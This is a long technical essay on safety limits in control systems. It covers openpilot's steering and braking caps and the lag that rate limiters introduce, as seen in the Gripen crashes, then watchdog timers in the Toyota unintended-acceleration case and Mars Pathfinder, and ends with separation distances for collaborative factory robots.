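openpilot puts fixed caps on its acceleration commands, generally 2 m/s² for speeding up and 3.5 m/s² for braking. To avoid hitting a stopped car, a car travelling at 20 m/s must start braking at a time to collision of almost 2.9 s if it brakes at 3.5 m/s², compared with 1.25 s at 8 m/s². openpilot can therefore handle ordinary traffic but not a late emergency stop, which requires the driver to brake or the factory AEB to intervene. Teslas running openpilot keep their factory AEB, according to the release notes *openpilot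 0.9.9* (2025).

The driving computer also sends the panda a heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops for a few seconds, the firmware returns to its silent mode. When the driving computer crashes, its steering commands stop at once, because the panda does not repeat old ones. A delay of a few seconds would be far too long if the car kept steering during it.

Because these checks compare a number with a threshold, Comma can test them thoroughly. Its tests must run every line of the safety code. *openpilot 0.11* describes how the company shortened the tests by concentrating on values just inside and just outside each limit. Comma also runs mutation tests, in which a program introduces small errors into the code and checks that at least one test fails. The mutation tests took 45 minutes with the old software and take 30 seconds with the new software. Such tests give good evidence that the firmware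 enforces a limit of 15 units, but they don't show that 15 is safe for a particular car.

### How long it takes to move one metre sideways

*Safety* says that Comma follows ISO 11270 for its lane-keeping limits and ISO 15622 for its adaptive cruise control limits. It gives 0.9 s as the time that maximum actuation takes to move the car 1 m sideways under the steering limits. This is separate from the 0.9 s that torque takes to build up on General Motors cars.

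Engineers usually cite ISO 11270 as limiting sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² and sideways jerk to 5 m/s³. Criticality Metrics' *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)*, an entry in a catalogue of measures for dangerous traffic situations, gives a similar jerk limit of 0.5 g per second, or 4.9 m/s³, from UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment. It notes that ISO 11270 also has a limit.

If a car could reach a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² immediately, it would move ½ × 3 × t² metres sideways in *t* seconds. It would move 1 m in √(2/3) = 0.82 s.

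With the jerk held to 5 m/s³, the acceleration takes 0.6 s to reach 3 m/s². Integrating the jerk three times gives a sideways movement of 5t³/6, which is 0.18 m after 0.6 s, when the car is moving sideways at 0.9 m/s. The remaining 0.82 m takes another 0.5 s at constant acceleration, for a total of 1.1 s.

Comma's 0.9 s lies between these results. This may be because UN Regulation 79 averages the jerk over half a second. If ISO 11270 is read the same way, the acceleration can jump to 2.5 m/s² at once and rise to 3 m/s² half a second later. The car then moves 1 m in 0.88 s, which rounds to Comma's figure.

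The choice of 1 m is generous to the system. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has only 0.8 m on each side, so after 1 m it is already over the line. It also does not stop there. The next table shows how far a car moves from its path if a fault commands the strongest permitted steering and the driver does nothing:

| Time since the fault began | 3 m/s² at once | Building up at 5 m/s³ |
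|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.4 m | 0.1 m |
| 1.0 s | 1.5 m | 0.8 m |
| 1.5 s | 3.4 m | 2.2 m |
| 2.0 s | 6.0 m | 4.4 m |

Suppose the driver takes one second to respond in the slower case. By then the car has moved 0.8 m sideways and is drifting at 2.1 m/s. Even if the driver immediately steers back at 3 m/s², the car moves another 0.7 m before it stops drifting. It ends up 1.5 m from its original path, with 0.7 m of the car in the next lane.

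A driver who is holding the wheel feels the torque and may resist it well before a second has passed. A driver with their hands in their lap has to notice the movement, find the wheel and turn it, which can easily take two seconds. By then the car may have crossed more than a full lane. A limit derived from 0.9 s therefore fits a driver with hands on the wheel much better than a driver who is only watching the road. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* nevertheless accepts either a camera that monitors the driver or a detector for hands on the wheel, although it says that standard openpilot has both.

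### Limits that have to fit the car

The ISO limits concern the movement of the car, but openpilot sends a torque or a steering angle. How strongly the car responds depends on its speed. For a car that accepts steering angles, and ignoring tyre slip, the steering wheel rate that produces a given sideways jerk is

steering wheel rate = jerk × wheelbase × steering ratio / speed²

The steering ratio is the angle of the steering wheel divided by the angle of the front wheels. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m and a ratio of 13.7, a jerk of 5 m/s³ corresponds to 106 degrees per second at 36 km/h but only 12 degrees per second at 108 km/h. A fixed cap of 25 degrees per second would permit a jerk of 1.2 m/s³ at the lower speed and 10.6 m/s³ at the higher one. It would make city driving sluggish and still allow more than twice the ISO limit on a motorway. (Tyre slip makes real cars respond less sharply at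 high speed, which narrows the difference.)

The code for some Toyotas only partly accounted for this effect. It halved the permitted change in angle between 18 and 90 km/h, whereas the formula gives a 25-fold reduction. For its Tesla version, Comma replaced such a scheme with limits on sideways acceleration and jerk that are the same at every speed. *openpilot 0.9.9* says that Toyota, Ford and Nissan models with angle control were to follow.

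Torque is harder to translate, because the same torque turns the wheel by different amounts in different cars. Comma relies partly on injection tests, in which engineers send the worst command that the limits allow and measure how the car responds. The car's own steering computer also applies limits, since openpilot uses messages that the manufacturer designed for driver assistance. Comma once demonstrated the importance of those limits on a closed airstrip. It sent parking commands and a false speed signal to a Prius at high speed, and the engineer who wrote about the test thought the car was going to flip.

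Some of openpilot's limits come from trial and error with these steering computers. According to a comment in the Toyota code, the downward step must stay below 45 units because the RAV4 otherwise reports a fault, while the Prius seems to accept 50. Certain Subarus appear to stop accepting steering commands if the wheel turns too fast, so openpilot briefly withdraws its steering request when the measured rate has exceeded 25 degrees per second for seven commands. According to a comment in the code, "These limits aren't exact", and the car's real limit may involve the total change in angle over a longer period, but 25 degrees per second works well for now.

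The Subaru number is therefore an estimate of when the steering computer will reject steering commands, and is not based on a driver's reaction time. If the estimate is too high, the driver may suddenly lose steering assistance mid-bend.

### Wrong commands that stay within the limits

Comma's page *Limitations* warns that "unexpected steering may occur" and that openpilot may not steer to avoid stopped vehicles, construction barriers, pedestrians or other objects. The firmware cannot catch such errors, because a smooth turn toward a barrier can involve the same messages as a smooth turn into a motorway exit.

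A mild error gives the driver more time but is easier to miss. If the network wrongly steers with a sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s², the car reaches the edge of the lane after 1.8 s. At 108 km/h it travels 54 m in that time, and the torque on the wheel stays far below the maximum.

The network can also fail to steer when it should, and a car that does not steer on a bend leaves its lane. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* says that in a system with a supervising driver, "doing nothing is always a safe option". This is a sensible rule for the firmware, which can block a command but cannot work out a better one. At 108 km/h on a bend with a radius of 500 m, however, a car must accelerate sideways at 1.8 m/s² to follow the road. If the front wheels straightened instantly, the car would be 0.8 m off its path after 0.94 s, about as quickly as in the worst permitted steering fault.

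Becker, Yount and colleagues therefore treat too little steering as a separate hazard in their 2018 study for NHTSA, *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*. Comma's 2018 requirements also covered a sudden loss of steering torque in a turn, and required that the driver have at least one second before the car strayed significantly. A check on outgoing messages cannot guarantee that second, because the time available depends on the car's speed, the sharpness of the bend and how gradually the steering computer reduces its torque.

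openpilot relies on the driver to correct all these errors. It uses a camera to monitor the driver and issues alerts when it detects signs of distraction. Comma forbids modified versions from disabling this monitoring and bans users who break the rule from its servers. After improving phone detection in 2026, Comma reported that phone use with openpilot on fell significantly in a sample of 71 devices. The result is encouraging, but the devices were running development versions, whose users may not be typical, and there was no comparison group. Less phone use also doesn't show how quickly these drivers would correct a wrong turn.

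### How a rate limit makes a correction late

A rate limit can also cause trouble when every command is correct. If a controller tells the steering wheel to swing 10 degrees to each side once per second, the wheel has to turn at 63 degrees per second at the fastest point of each swing. A limiter that allows only 25 degrees per second would prevent the wheel from following those commands.

The wheel now turns at a constant 25 degrees per second in one direction or the other. Each swing lasts half a second and covers 12.5 degrees, so the wheel reaches only 6.25 degrees to each side. It also reverses late. When the request starts to fall from its peak of 10 degrees, the wheel is still below the requested angle and keeps moving outward until the two meet at 6.25 degrees. By then the request is 0.14 s past its peak, which is 51 degrees of its 360-degree cycle.

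For a request with amplitude *A* and a rate limit *R*, the general formula is

lag = arccos(πR / 2Aω)

where ω is 2π times the number of cycles per second. It holds if the request's highest rate, Aω, is more than about 1.9 times the limit, so that the wheel never catches up between reversals.

| Requested swing | Actual swing | Lag | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 4° | almost none | almost none |
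| 10° | 6.25° | 51° | 0.14 s |
| 15° | 6.25° | 65° | 0.18 s |
| 20° | 6.25° | 72° | 0.20 s |

The delay depends on the size of the requested correction. The limiter has no effect on swings of less than 4 degrees at this frequency, so a test with small corrections would not reveal the delay. After a gust of wind or a late response to a bend, the controller commands a larger correction, which arrives late.

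Late corrections can keep an oscillation going. When a car drifts to the right, the controller steers left. If the steering is still turned left after the car has returned to the middle, the car overshoots and the controller has to correct in the other direction. The phase margin is the additional lag a control loop can tolerate before such an oscillation sustains itself. It is often between 30 and 60 degrees, so a lag of 51 degrees can use up all of it.

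The smaller swing partly compensates for the delay, because weaker corrections overshoot less. This helps little if the vehicle needs strong corrections to remain stable. A person at the controls can increase the lag, because someone who sees no response tends to push harder, which makes the request larger.

### The Gripen accidents

The best-known example comes from the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter aircraft. Its designers made it unstable in pitch to improve its agility, so a computer must continually move the control surfaces to stop the nose from swinging up or down. The pilot's stick commands go through the same computer and move the same surfaces.

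On 2 February 1989, the first prototype was landing at Linköping in gusty wind at the end of its sixth flight. It began to pitch up and down, the oscillation grew, and the aircraft hit the runway and broke up. The pilot, Lars Rådeström, survived. Saab revised the control software and continued the programme.

On 8 August 1993, Rådeström was flying a production Gripen in a display over Stockholm. During a low turn he moved the stick quickly and far, and the control surfaces reached their maximum rate, so they could no longer both carry out his commands and stabilise the aircraft in time. He tried to correct the resulting movement, but each correction took effect late, and he ejected within seconds. The aircraft crashed on an island in the middle of the city, close to large crowds, but killed no one.

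In both accidents, the control surfaces reached their rate limits while the pilot and computer were countering an oscillation. The second accident happened more than four years after the first, although Saab had worked on the problem in between. Such a fault is hard to find partly because the aircraft flies normally as long as the commands remain moderate.

Unlike the Gripen, a car at ordinary speeds does not start to swing if nobody corrects the steering, so an oscillation caused by a limiter would more likely appear as weaving within the lane. But an alarmed driver who steers against a delayed correction could make the oscillation stronger, as the Gripen pilot's corrections did.

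### Remedies

Saab added a rate limiter with phase compensation. An ordinary limiter's output keeps moving in the old direction until the request meets it. The compensated version measures the difference between request and output, filters it and subtracts it from the request before applying the limit. The output then reverses almost as soon as the request does. In the steering example, the wheel would still swing only 6.25 degrees to each side, but with hardly any lag. But the output may temporarily move away from the requested value, and the filter then has to bring the two back together gradually.

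Some controllers add up past errors to remove a persistent deviation. While a limiter holds back the command, the sum keeps growing, so the controller continues to steer after the car has returned to its path. openpilot's car code reports the command it actually sent, so the steering controller can stop adding up errors while a limit is active. Designers can also avoid the problem by choosing a gentler controller or a faster actuator, so that requests rarely reach the limit.

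Openpilot's steering commands do reach rate limits in practice. In 2026 Comma added a test in which openpilot steers the car in a slow wave, one cycle every two seconds, with a peak sideways acceleration of 1 m/s². At 30 mph (48 km/h), a Tesla Model Y followed the command closely, but a Kia EV6 hit a steering rate limit. An earlier release, *openpilot 0.10*, fixed a steering wheel oscillation in some Hyundai models on the highway. Comma's notes do not give the cause, so it is unclear whether a limiter was responsible.

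openpilot also learns how long each car takes to respond to a steering command, and the driving software uses this value to plan ahead. During training, Comma exposes the network to delays and to errors in the estimated delay so that it learns to cope with both. This works well for a delay that is roughly constant. A rate limiter's delay rises from almost nothing to 0.2 s as the requested swing grows from 4 to 20 degrees, so a value learned in calm driving will be too small in a sharp manoeuvre.

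## Toyota's throttle computer: what a watchdog timer can and cannot detect

Like openpilot's heartbeat, a watchdog timer detects software that has stopped working, but it works within a single vehicle computer. If the software does not restart the timer in time, the watchdog resets the computer. How much protection this gives depends on which part of the software restarts the timer. This became central to a long dispute over whether Toyota cars had accelerated on their own.

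### From a simple timer to checks on every task

An engine computer runs many small programs, called tasks, and an operating system decides which one runs next. One task reads the accelerator pedal, another moves the throttle and others fire the spark plugs. A clock circuit also interrupts the processor at fixed intervals to run a short timekeeping routine. Programmers can easily put the code that restarts the watchdog timer in this routine, but the routine may keep running after a task has permanently stopped. A watchdog restarted this way can detect a frozen processor but can miss a stopped task.

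An ordinary watchdog also cannot detect a program stuck in a loop that contains the command to restart the timer, but a windowed watchdog can, because it rejects restarts that come too early as well as too late. D-Robotics' *Watchdog*, the documentation for a robot computer, defines the window as the time between a first and a second timeout. If the window opens 5 ms after the last restart and closes at 15 ms, a loop that sends the command every 0.1 ms causes a reset almost immediately.

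A question-and-answer watchdog sends the software a number and checks its reply. CentOS Automotive SIG lists mathematical functions and bit operations as examples of how the software can compute the reply. A loop that repeats the same command fails when the correct answer changes. The test also checks some of the processor's arithmetic, but not the calculation that sets the throttle.

The software has to check every task to detect a single dead one. Beningo's *A Watchdog Timer Is Needed in Every Embedded Device* recommends that each task set a flag when it runs, and that a supervising task restart the timer only if all the flags are set.

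AUTOSAR, a software standard shared by many carmakers, goes further. Programmers place checkpoints in a task, and a program called the Watchdog Manager monitors them in three ways:

- Alive supervision counts how often a task reaches a checkpoint. A 10 ms task should reach it about ten times in 100 ms, so the designer might allow between nine and eleven.
- Deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints, for example from reading the pedal to writing the throttle command.
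- Logical supervision checks the order. If the task must read the pedal, check the reading and then calculate the throttle angle, jumping straight from the first step to the third counts as a fault.

Designers need to combine these types of supervision. If the software measures a deadline only when the task reaches the second checkpoint, it will miss a task that never gets there, but alive supervision will detect the missing count. The manager keeps a local status for each supervised part of the software and a global status for the whole. The change history in AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* dates deadline supervision, logical supervision and support for windowed watchdogs to December 2009, several years after Toyota designed the 2005 Camry.

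### How long the timer should wait

Suppose a fault in a throttle computer can cause harm after 200 ms, and the computer needs 60 ms to shut off the actuator. It has at most 140 ms to detect the fault. If a 10 ms task restarts the watchdog each time it runs and the timeout is 100 ms, 40 ms of margin remain. Detection takes between 90 and 100 ms, depending on how long after the last restart the task stops.

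A timer that runs 10% slow takes 110 ms to expire, which leaves a margin of 30 ms. Checking tasks through flags adds a longer delay. Suppose a supervising task checks the flags every 50 ms, and another task fails just after setting its flag. At the next check, 50 ms later, the supervisor finds the flag set and restarts the timer. At the check after that, it finds the flag missing and stops restarting the timer, which expires 150 ms after the failure, 10 ms too late. A hardware timeout of 60 ms would reduce the total to 110 ms.

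A very short timeout makes the computer reset when nothing is wrong. With a timeout of 15 ms, the watchdog resets the computer if the 10 ms task is only 5 ms late. Suppose this happens once in ten million runs because several other tasks need the processor at the same moment. The task runs 100 times a second, so each car's computer would reset about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would have 3,600 unnecessary resets a day.

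The computer stops doing its job during a reset. A driver may not notice a brief gap in throttle control, but a steering computer that restarts in a bend stops assisting when the driver needs it. If heavy load caused the delay and the load continues, the computer may reset again as soon as it restarts. A 100 ms timeout tolerates such delays and still fits the budget for a fault that takes 200 ms to cause harm, so shortening it to 15 ms would gain nothing.

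### The Camry's two processors

Toyota introduced an electronic throttle in the 2002 Camry. In earlier models, a mechanical linkage connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle valve, which controls how much air enters the engine and so how much power it produces. In the new system, sensors measure the pedal position, a computer calculates a throttle angle and a motor turns the valve.

Between 2000 and 2010, NHTSA received 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration across all makes, including 3,054 about Toyota vehicles. NHTSA asked NASA to examine whether the electronics could be the cause. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) is the main account of that work and concentrates on the 2005 Camry with a four-cylinder engine.

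To guard against a frozen processor, the Camry's main processor and a second processor exchanged watchdog pulses and monitored each other, according to NASA's software appendix. The power supply circuit monitored the second processor and could reset both. The main processor rebooted in 94 ms and the second in 134 ms, too fast for anyone to notice while driving. The car's event data recorder did not record these reboots.

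At 30 m/s, a car travels 2.8 m during the main processor's 94 ms reboot. If the actuator stayed active until the reboot finished, those 94 ms would replace the 60 ms shutdown time in the earlier example. With 200 ms until harm, 106 ms would remain for detection, so a 100 ms timeout would leave a 6 ms margin.

### What NASA found

NASA's software team worked from April to August 2010 in offices that Toyota controlled. It searched more than 280,000 lines of code with automated tools, built models of the throttle functions and measured how long individual functions could take to run. It found no software path that would open the throttle without input from the driver.

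NASA identified two hypothetical ways the electronics could cause unintended acceleration without leaving a fault code. One required two specific electrical faults in the pedal sensors, which together would look like a driver pressing the pedal. The other was a software malfunction in the main processor that opened the throttle, kept fuel and ignition working and went undetected by the second processor. NASA had no evidence that either had happened on the road. It concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings in the complaints, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

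Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was less careful. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him as saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period."

CNNMoney's *U.S. auto safety agency NHTSA needs improvement* (2012) describes a later National Academy of Sciences review that supported NASA's conclusion and found that NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation. The known causes were floor mats that trapped the pedal, pedals that stuck and drivers who pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. But the reviewers were troubled that NHTSA could not convincingly answer questions about electronics.

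### Using the absence of resets as evidence

Toyota cited the watchdog in arguing that its software was sound. NASA had found recursion in the code, meaning that a function calls itself, directly or through other functions. Recursion can continue forever or use up the stack, a limited area of memory that running functions share. Toyota answered that an endless loop would trigger the watchdog, and that no reset had occurred during its tests. Similarly, it argued that a stack overflow would probably corrupt other memory, and that this would cause misbehaviour and then a reset.

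This argument works only if such faults reliably lead to a reset. An endless loop that blocks the processor probably does, and NASA thought a reset highly likely if tasks ran out of computing time. A corrupted value in memory leads to a reset much less reliably, because the processor can keep running on schedule with a wrong number. NASA described Toyota's claim about the stack as an assumption.

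Toyota had also calculated that the stack needed at most 1,688 of its 4,096 bytes, or 41%, but the tool it used could not account for recursion. An expert witness later calculated a much higher figure.

NASA's timing analysis supported Toyota on one point. Every function for which it obtained a worst-case running time needed less than 10% of the time available. For example, one that ran every 2 ms took 49 microseconds. However, the tool examined one task at a time, so it could not detect when several functions together used all the available time, as ten 100-microsecond functions would in a 1 ms period. A separate statistical model estimated a low probability of a reset from overload, even across the roughly one billion hours these Camrys drove each year.

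### The testimony in Bookout v. Toyota

In 2007, Jean Bookout lost control of her 2005 Camry in Oklahoma, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died in the crash. Bookout and representatives of Schwarz's estate sued three Toyota companies and the parts maker Aisan Industry (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013).

Michael Barr, an embedded software consultant, testified for the plaintiffs. He and three other engineers from his firm had studied Toyota's code over about 18 months. According to his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the main processor ran 24 tasks, and the software restarted the watchdog from the clock interrupt routine, so the watchdog could not detect the death of most tasks. He also said it tolerated processor overloads lasting up to 1.5 s. A car at 30 m/s travels 45 m in that time.

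The slides list what happened when each task died, based on vehicle tests and analysis of the code:

| Result when one task died | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The watchdog reset the computer | 1 |
| The engine stalled for another reason | 4 |
| A check by the second processor acted once the driver changed a pedal | 4 |
| Nothing detected the failure in at least one test | 15 |

Eight of the 15 undetected cases were tasks that switched the spark plugs on or off. Losing one of these would more plausibly make the engine run badly than make the car surge, so counting all 15 cases overstates the danger.

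The most serious case was the death of what Barr calls Task X, which calculated the throttle command. If Task X died, the motor control task would keep the throttle at the last command, whatever the driver did with the accelerator. Task X also contained all five of the software's fail-safe modes and most of the code that recorded faults, so a single failure could disable both the throttle calculation and the functions meant to respond to that failure.

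In one vehicle test, the driver had set the cruise control to 68 mph (109 km/h). After Task X died, the car accelerated past 90 mph (145 km/h), and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. The second processor had a check that compared brake signals and could cut the engine, but only pressing or releasing the brake pedal could trigger it. If the driver was already braking when the task died, even lightly, the check acted only after the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few drivers would do in a car that is speeding up.

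These tests are good evidence of what the Camry did once Task X had stopped, but they do not establish how often the task stopped in ordinary driving.

Barr proposed several causes. A single changed bit in the operating system's data could remove a task from the schedule. He also calculated that the stack could reach 94% of its capacity before counting recursion, which would leave only about 250 bytes for it. His figure was higher than Toyota's estimate, which left out about 350 functions and the memory that the operating system uses when it switches tasks.

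Barr and NASA also disagree about the code. NASA wrote that the software kept multiple copies of throttle control variables to protect them from corruption, while Barr says the target throttle angle had no such copy. NASA listed an abnormal return value from the operating system among the conditions for a reset, while Barr says the watchdog software discarded most of these error codes. Barr had more time with the code and reviewed the second processor's software, which NASA never received. But he was a paid witness for one side, his 800-page report is not public, and Toyota's code is confidential, so outside engineers cannot settle these points.

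### Toyota's answer and what remains unproven

Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash and blamed driver error. In a deposition that Barr quotes, a Toyota engineer, Ishii, said that all automotive software has bugs and that the issue is whether a bug is "an important material bug". Toyota's expert argued that the throttle system had several layers of protection and that the brake check was a deliberate fail-safe. Barr's objection to the brake check is convincing, since a fail-safe for a runaway throttle should not wait for the driver to release the brake. Barr also claims that Toyota's expert never rebutted his analysis of the watchdog, but the source for this is his own slides.

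The complaint data also support Toyota to some extent. NASA found no consistent increase in complaints when Toyota's models changed to electronic throttles, although complaints did rise after publicity. Some models had slightly more complaints after the change, some had slightly fewer and some showed no effect. This pattern is evidence against a common software fault but not against a rare one. NASA put reports of unintended acceleration at about one in 1.4 billion miles, which a single test car would need about 2,700 years to cover at a nonstop 60 mph.

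The role of the brakes is also disputed, because a driver can normally overcome an open throttle by braking. NASA found no electrical path through which the throttle system could disable the brakes. NHTSA showed that a six-cylinder 2005 Camry travelling at up to 30 mph could slow at 0.25 g with the throttle open to 35 degrees, even without brake assistance, if the driver pressed the brake pedal with 112 pounds of force (about 500 N). At larger throttle openings, pumping the brakes can use up the vacuum that assists them. Barr thought this fitted accounts of cars that sped up when drivers pumped the brakes, since many drivers do not fully release the pedal between presses and so would not have triggered the brake check.

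Nobody has established which explanation is correct for Bookout's car. Barr argued that Task X had more likely than not died undetected. He noted that the car travelled farther before stopping than a closed throttle would explain, that witness testimony indicated the driver was braking, and that there was no sign of a trapped pedal or mechanical defect. He acknowledged that he could not identify the specific software defect with certainty. Restarting the engine erased the evidence, and the 2005 Camry's data recorder stored nothing from before a crash.

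On 24 October 2013, the jury found Toyota liable and awarded 3 million dollars in compensation, and the parties settled before it decided on punitive damages. A civil jury only has to find a claim more likely true than not. *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Center for Auto Safety, 2013) reproduces a statement from that month in which Barr wrote that his team had found the malfunction NASA was looking for. His team found a way the malfunction could occur, which is strong evidence of a design weakness but not a record of the malfunction occurring in Bookout's car.

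### Mars Pathfinder: a missed deadline with a traceable cause

Such a fault is much easier to resolve when software detects it and engineers can reproduce it, as NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission shows. Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997 with a small rover, Sojourner. The first trouble came a few days into the mission, according to *Mars Rover Experience with Threads* (Jones, 1997). The problem was in the spacecraft's main computer, which was on the lander, not the rover.

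*What really happened on Mars* (Reeves, 1997) is an account by the engineer who led the software team. The computer exchanged data with its instruments in cycles of 125 ms. One task distributed the data from the current cycle, another set up the next cycle, and each checked that the other had finished. When the setup task found that the distribution task had missed its deadline, it reset the computer. In AUTOSAR's terms, this check was closer to deadline supervision than to a simple watchdog.

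The distribution task was late because of a priority inversion. A low-priority task that handled weather data had locked a shared resource when several medium-priority tasks interrupted it. The distribution task had a higher priority than all of them, but it needed the same lock and had to wait. The medium-priority tasks kept the processor busy, so the weather task could not release the lock before the deadline.

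Each reset got the computer working again and preserved the data already collected, but it delayed the rest of that day's activities until the next day. The resets did not remove the cause, so the failure could return whenever the same tasks were busy at the same time.

On Earth, the team repeatedly ran the same activities with a tool that recorded the sequence of events and stopped when the error occurred. The engineers reproduced the failure in less than 18 hours. The fix was to turn on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a task holding a lock the priority of the most important task waiting for it. They tested the change and sent it to Mars.

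The team had seen the failure before the landing but could not reproduce it, and gave it a low priority partly because they knew the computer would recover. That was a reasonable decision for a lander, which can sit still while its computer restarts. Frequent resets are more dangerous in a moving car, and NASA, whose data came from a single test by Toyota, noted that it had not tested enough to determine how the Camry would behave during them.

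Pathfinder's engineers also had the tools to investigate. NASA observed that Toyota had no way to capture the state of the software before an unintended acceleration. Beningo recommends writing the cause of every reset to permanent memory before restarting. Investigators could then have seen any resets in the Camry, but the record could not have included a task death that the watchdog never detected.

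### Code that is on time and wrong

A watchdog that monitored every task would have addressed much of Barr's criticism. While Task X is running, it recalculates the throttle command every 8 ms, so it normally overwrites a corrupted value almost at once. If the task stops, the corrupted value can remain. Alive supervision with a 100 ms timeout would end the fault after about 0.2 s, including the 94 ms reboot, instead of leaving the throttle open for 30 seconds.

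It would not help in NASA's other scenario, in which two faults in the pedal sensors produce the same signals as a driver pressing the pedal. All tasks would run on time and in the right order, and the software would correctly calculate the throttle angle from the wrong pedal position. Even a question-and-answer watchdog would receive the right replies and detect no fault.

Detecting this requires checking what the car is doing. Barr proposed that the second processor reset the computer if the driver was braking and the throttle did not close. The necessary signals were already available, so he estimated that this would add no cost per car. Such a check can detect the problem whether a dead task, a corrupted number or a faulty sensor opened the throttle, but a reset can fix only the first two. For a faulty sensor, the computer would also have to keep the throttle closed. When the U.S. Department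 of Transportation announced NASA's results, it said NHTSA was considering a rule to require brake override, which reduces engine power when the driver brakes.

Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* summarises the current recommendations in IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems. The watchdog should have its own clock, because if it shares the processor's clock, it stops when that clock does. Designers can also add a time window, or combine checks on timing with checks on the order in which the program's steps run. The standard limits the share of failures that designers may claim each technique detects, and the limit is highest for the combined checks.

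Modern chips make a watchdog's independence harder to judge. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* (In Compliance Magazine) describes how watchdogs moved from separate chips into processors and power supplies, and discusses using several watchdogs in safety-related systems with multiple processor cores. If one core restarts a watchdog for all the others, it can hide another core's failure, much as the Camry's interrupt routine could hide a dead task. The Camry already had a separate processor and a power supply that could force a reset, so adding hardware alone would not have solved its problem.

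Designers also have to decide which errors should stop the computer. The CentOS Automotive SIG configured its version of Linux to prioritize detecting unexpected conditions over recovering from them, so it halts after some errors that Linux would normally keep running after. Halting makes a fault harder to miss, but it is safe only if the car can cope with suddenly losing that computer.

D-Robotics puts 13 watchdog timers on one chip, including two for the processor that runs neural networks. Those two can reset the processor if it stops, but none of the 13 timers will run out if a network fails to recognise a pedestrian and still delivers its result on time.

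## Industrial robots: turning stopping time into a safe distance

A factory robot arm has a time budget much like a car's, but its operators can increase it by keeping people farther away. Factories have traditionally done this with a fence. Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with laser scanners or cameras that detect people, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes the sensors and their logic as an external observer. Because this observer is separate from the program that moves the arm, that program can be a learned controller, as in the Simplex architecture.

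### The protective separation distance

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share their workspace with people, defines the distance at which the robot must begin to stop:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is the distance the person covers while the system reacts and the robot stops.
- Sr is the distance the robot covers toward the person during the reaction time, before it starts to brake.
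- Ss is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion allowance, which is how far a hand or arm can get past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the system takes 0.1 s to react and the robot takes 0.4 s to stop from 1 m/s. A person walks toward it at 1.6 m/s, and the allowances add up to 0.3 m. The second column of results shows the effect of doubling the reaction time:

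| Term | Reaction 0.1 s | Reaction 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.80 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Separation distance | 1.40 m | 1.66 m |

The extra 0.1 s adds 0.26 m because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s. Doubling the stopping time to 0.8 s instead would raise the distance to 2.24 m. If the robot moves at 0.5 m/s with the same deceleration, it stops in 0.2 s and the distance falls to 0.88 m.

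More than half of the 1.4 m comes from the person's own movement, because the formula assumes that the person keeps walking toward the robot until it has stopped. The rules for following distances between cars, by contrast, subtract the lead car's braking distance from the required gap.

### Where 1.6 and 2 metres per second come from

The speeds come from ISO 13855, a standard for calculating how far from a dangerous machine to place a light curtain or scanner. It uses 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for hands and arms. According to Motion and Mechatronics' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025), if the arm speed gives a distance above 0.5 m, engineers may recalculate with the walking speed, but the distance must still be at least 0.5 m. The slower speed is presumably allowed because a person farther away has to take a step before their hand can reach the machine.

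The German accident insurers' association DGUV reports in *3D detection zone* (2026) that these speeds come partly from old studies of people feeding workpieces into machines such as presses. The speeds describe normal movements, not reflexes.

DGUV's research institute then checked them in a mixed-reality laboratory. Twenty volunteers each completed 40 work cycles, assembling parts at a real turntable beside a virtual robot. Their walking and hand speeds confirmed both constants. This is useful evidence for routine assembly work, but the volunteers had no reason to run, and 20 people are too few to show how fast the fastest person in a thousand moves.

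### Measuring how long a robot takes to stop

Stopping time depends on the robot's load and how far the load is from the joint. Suppose an arm carries 20 kg at a distance of 1 m from its joint, and the joint can brake with a torque of 50 Nm. Ignoring gravity and the weight of the arm itself, the load slows at 2.5 m/s² and takes 0.4 s to stop from 1 m/s, as in the example above. With a 10 kg load, it stops in 0.2 s and the separation distance falls to 0.98 m. If the arm instead pulls the 20 kg load in to 0.5 m while the joint turns at the same rate, the load moves half as fast and stops in 0.1 s.

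Manufacturers therefore have to measure stopping at many combinations of speed, load and extension. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, requires data at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum for each, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. An engineer who uses the figures for a light load and later fits a heavier gripper will have a safe distance that is too short.

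Engineers can measure the robot's reaction time and deceleration without access to its software. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, did so at the US standards institute NIST. They sent a robot past a light-beam sensor that responded within 0.3 ms and triggered a stop, and recorded where the robot came to rest at speeds from almost zero to 2 m/s. At a speed *v*, the distance is

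stopping distance = v × reaction time + v² / (2 × deceleration)
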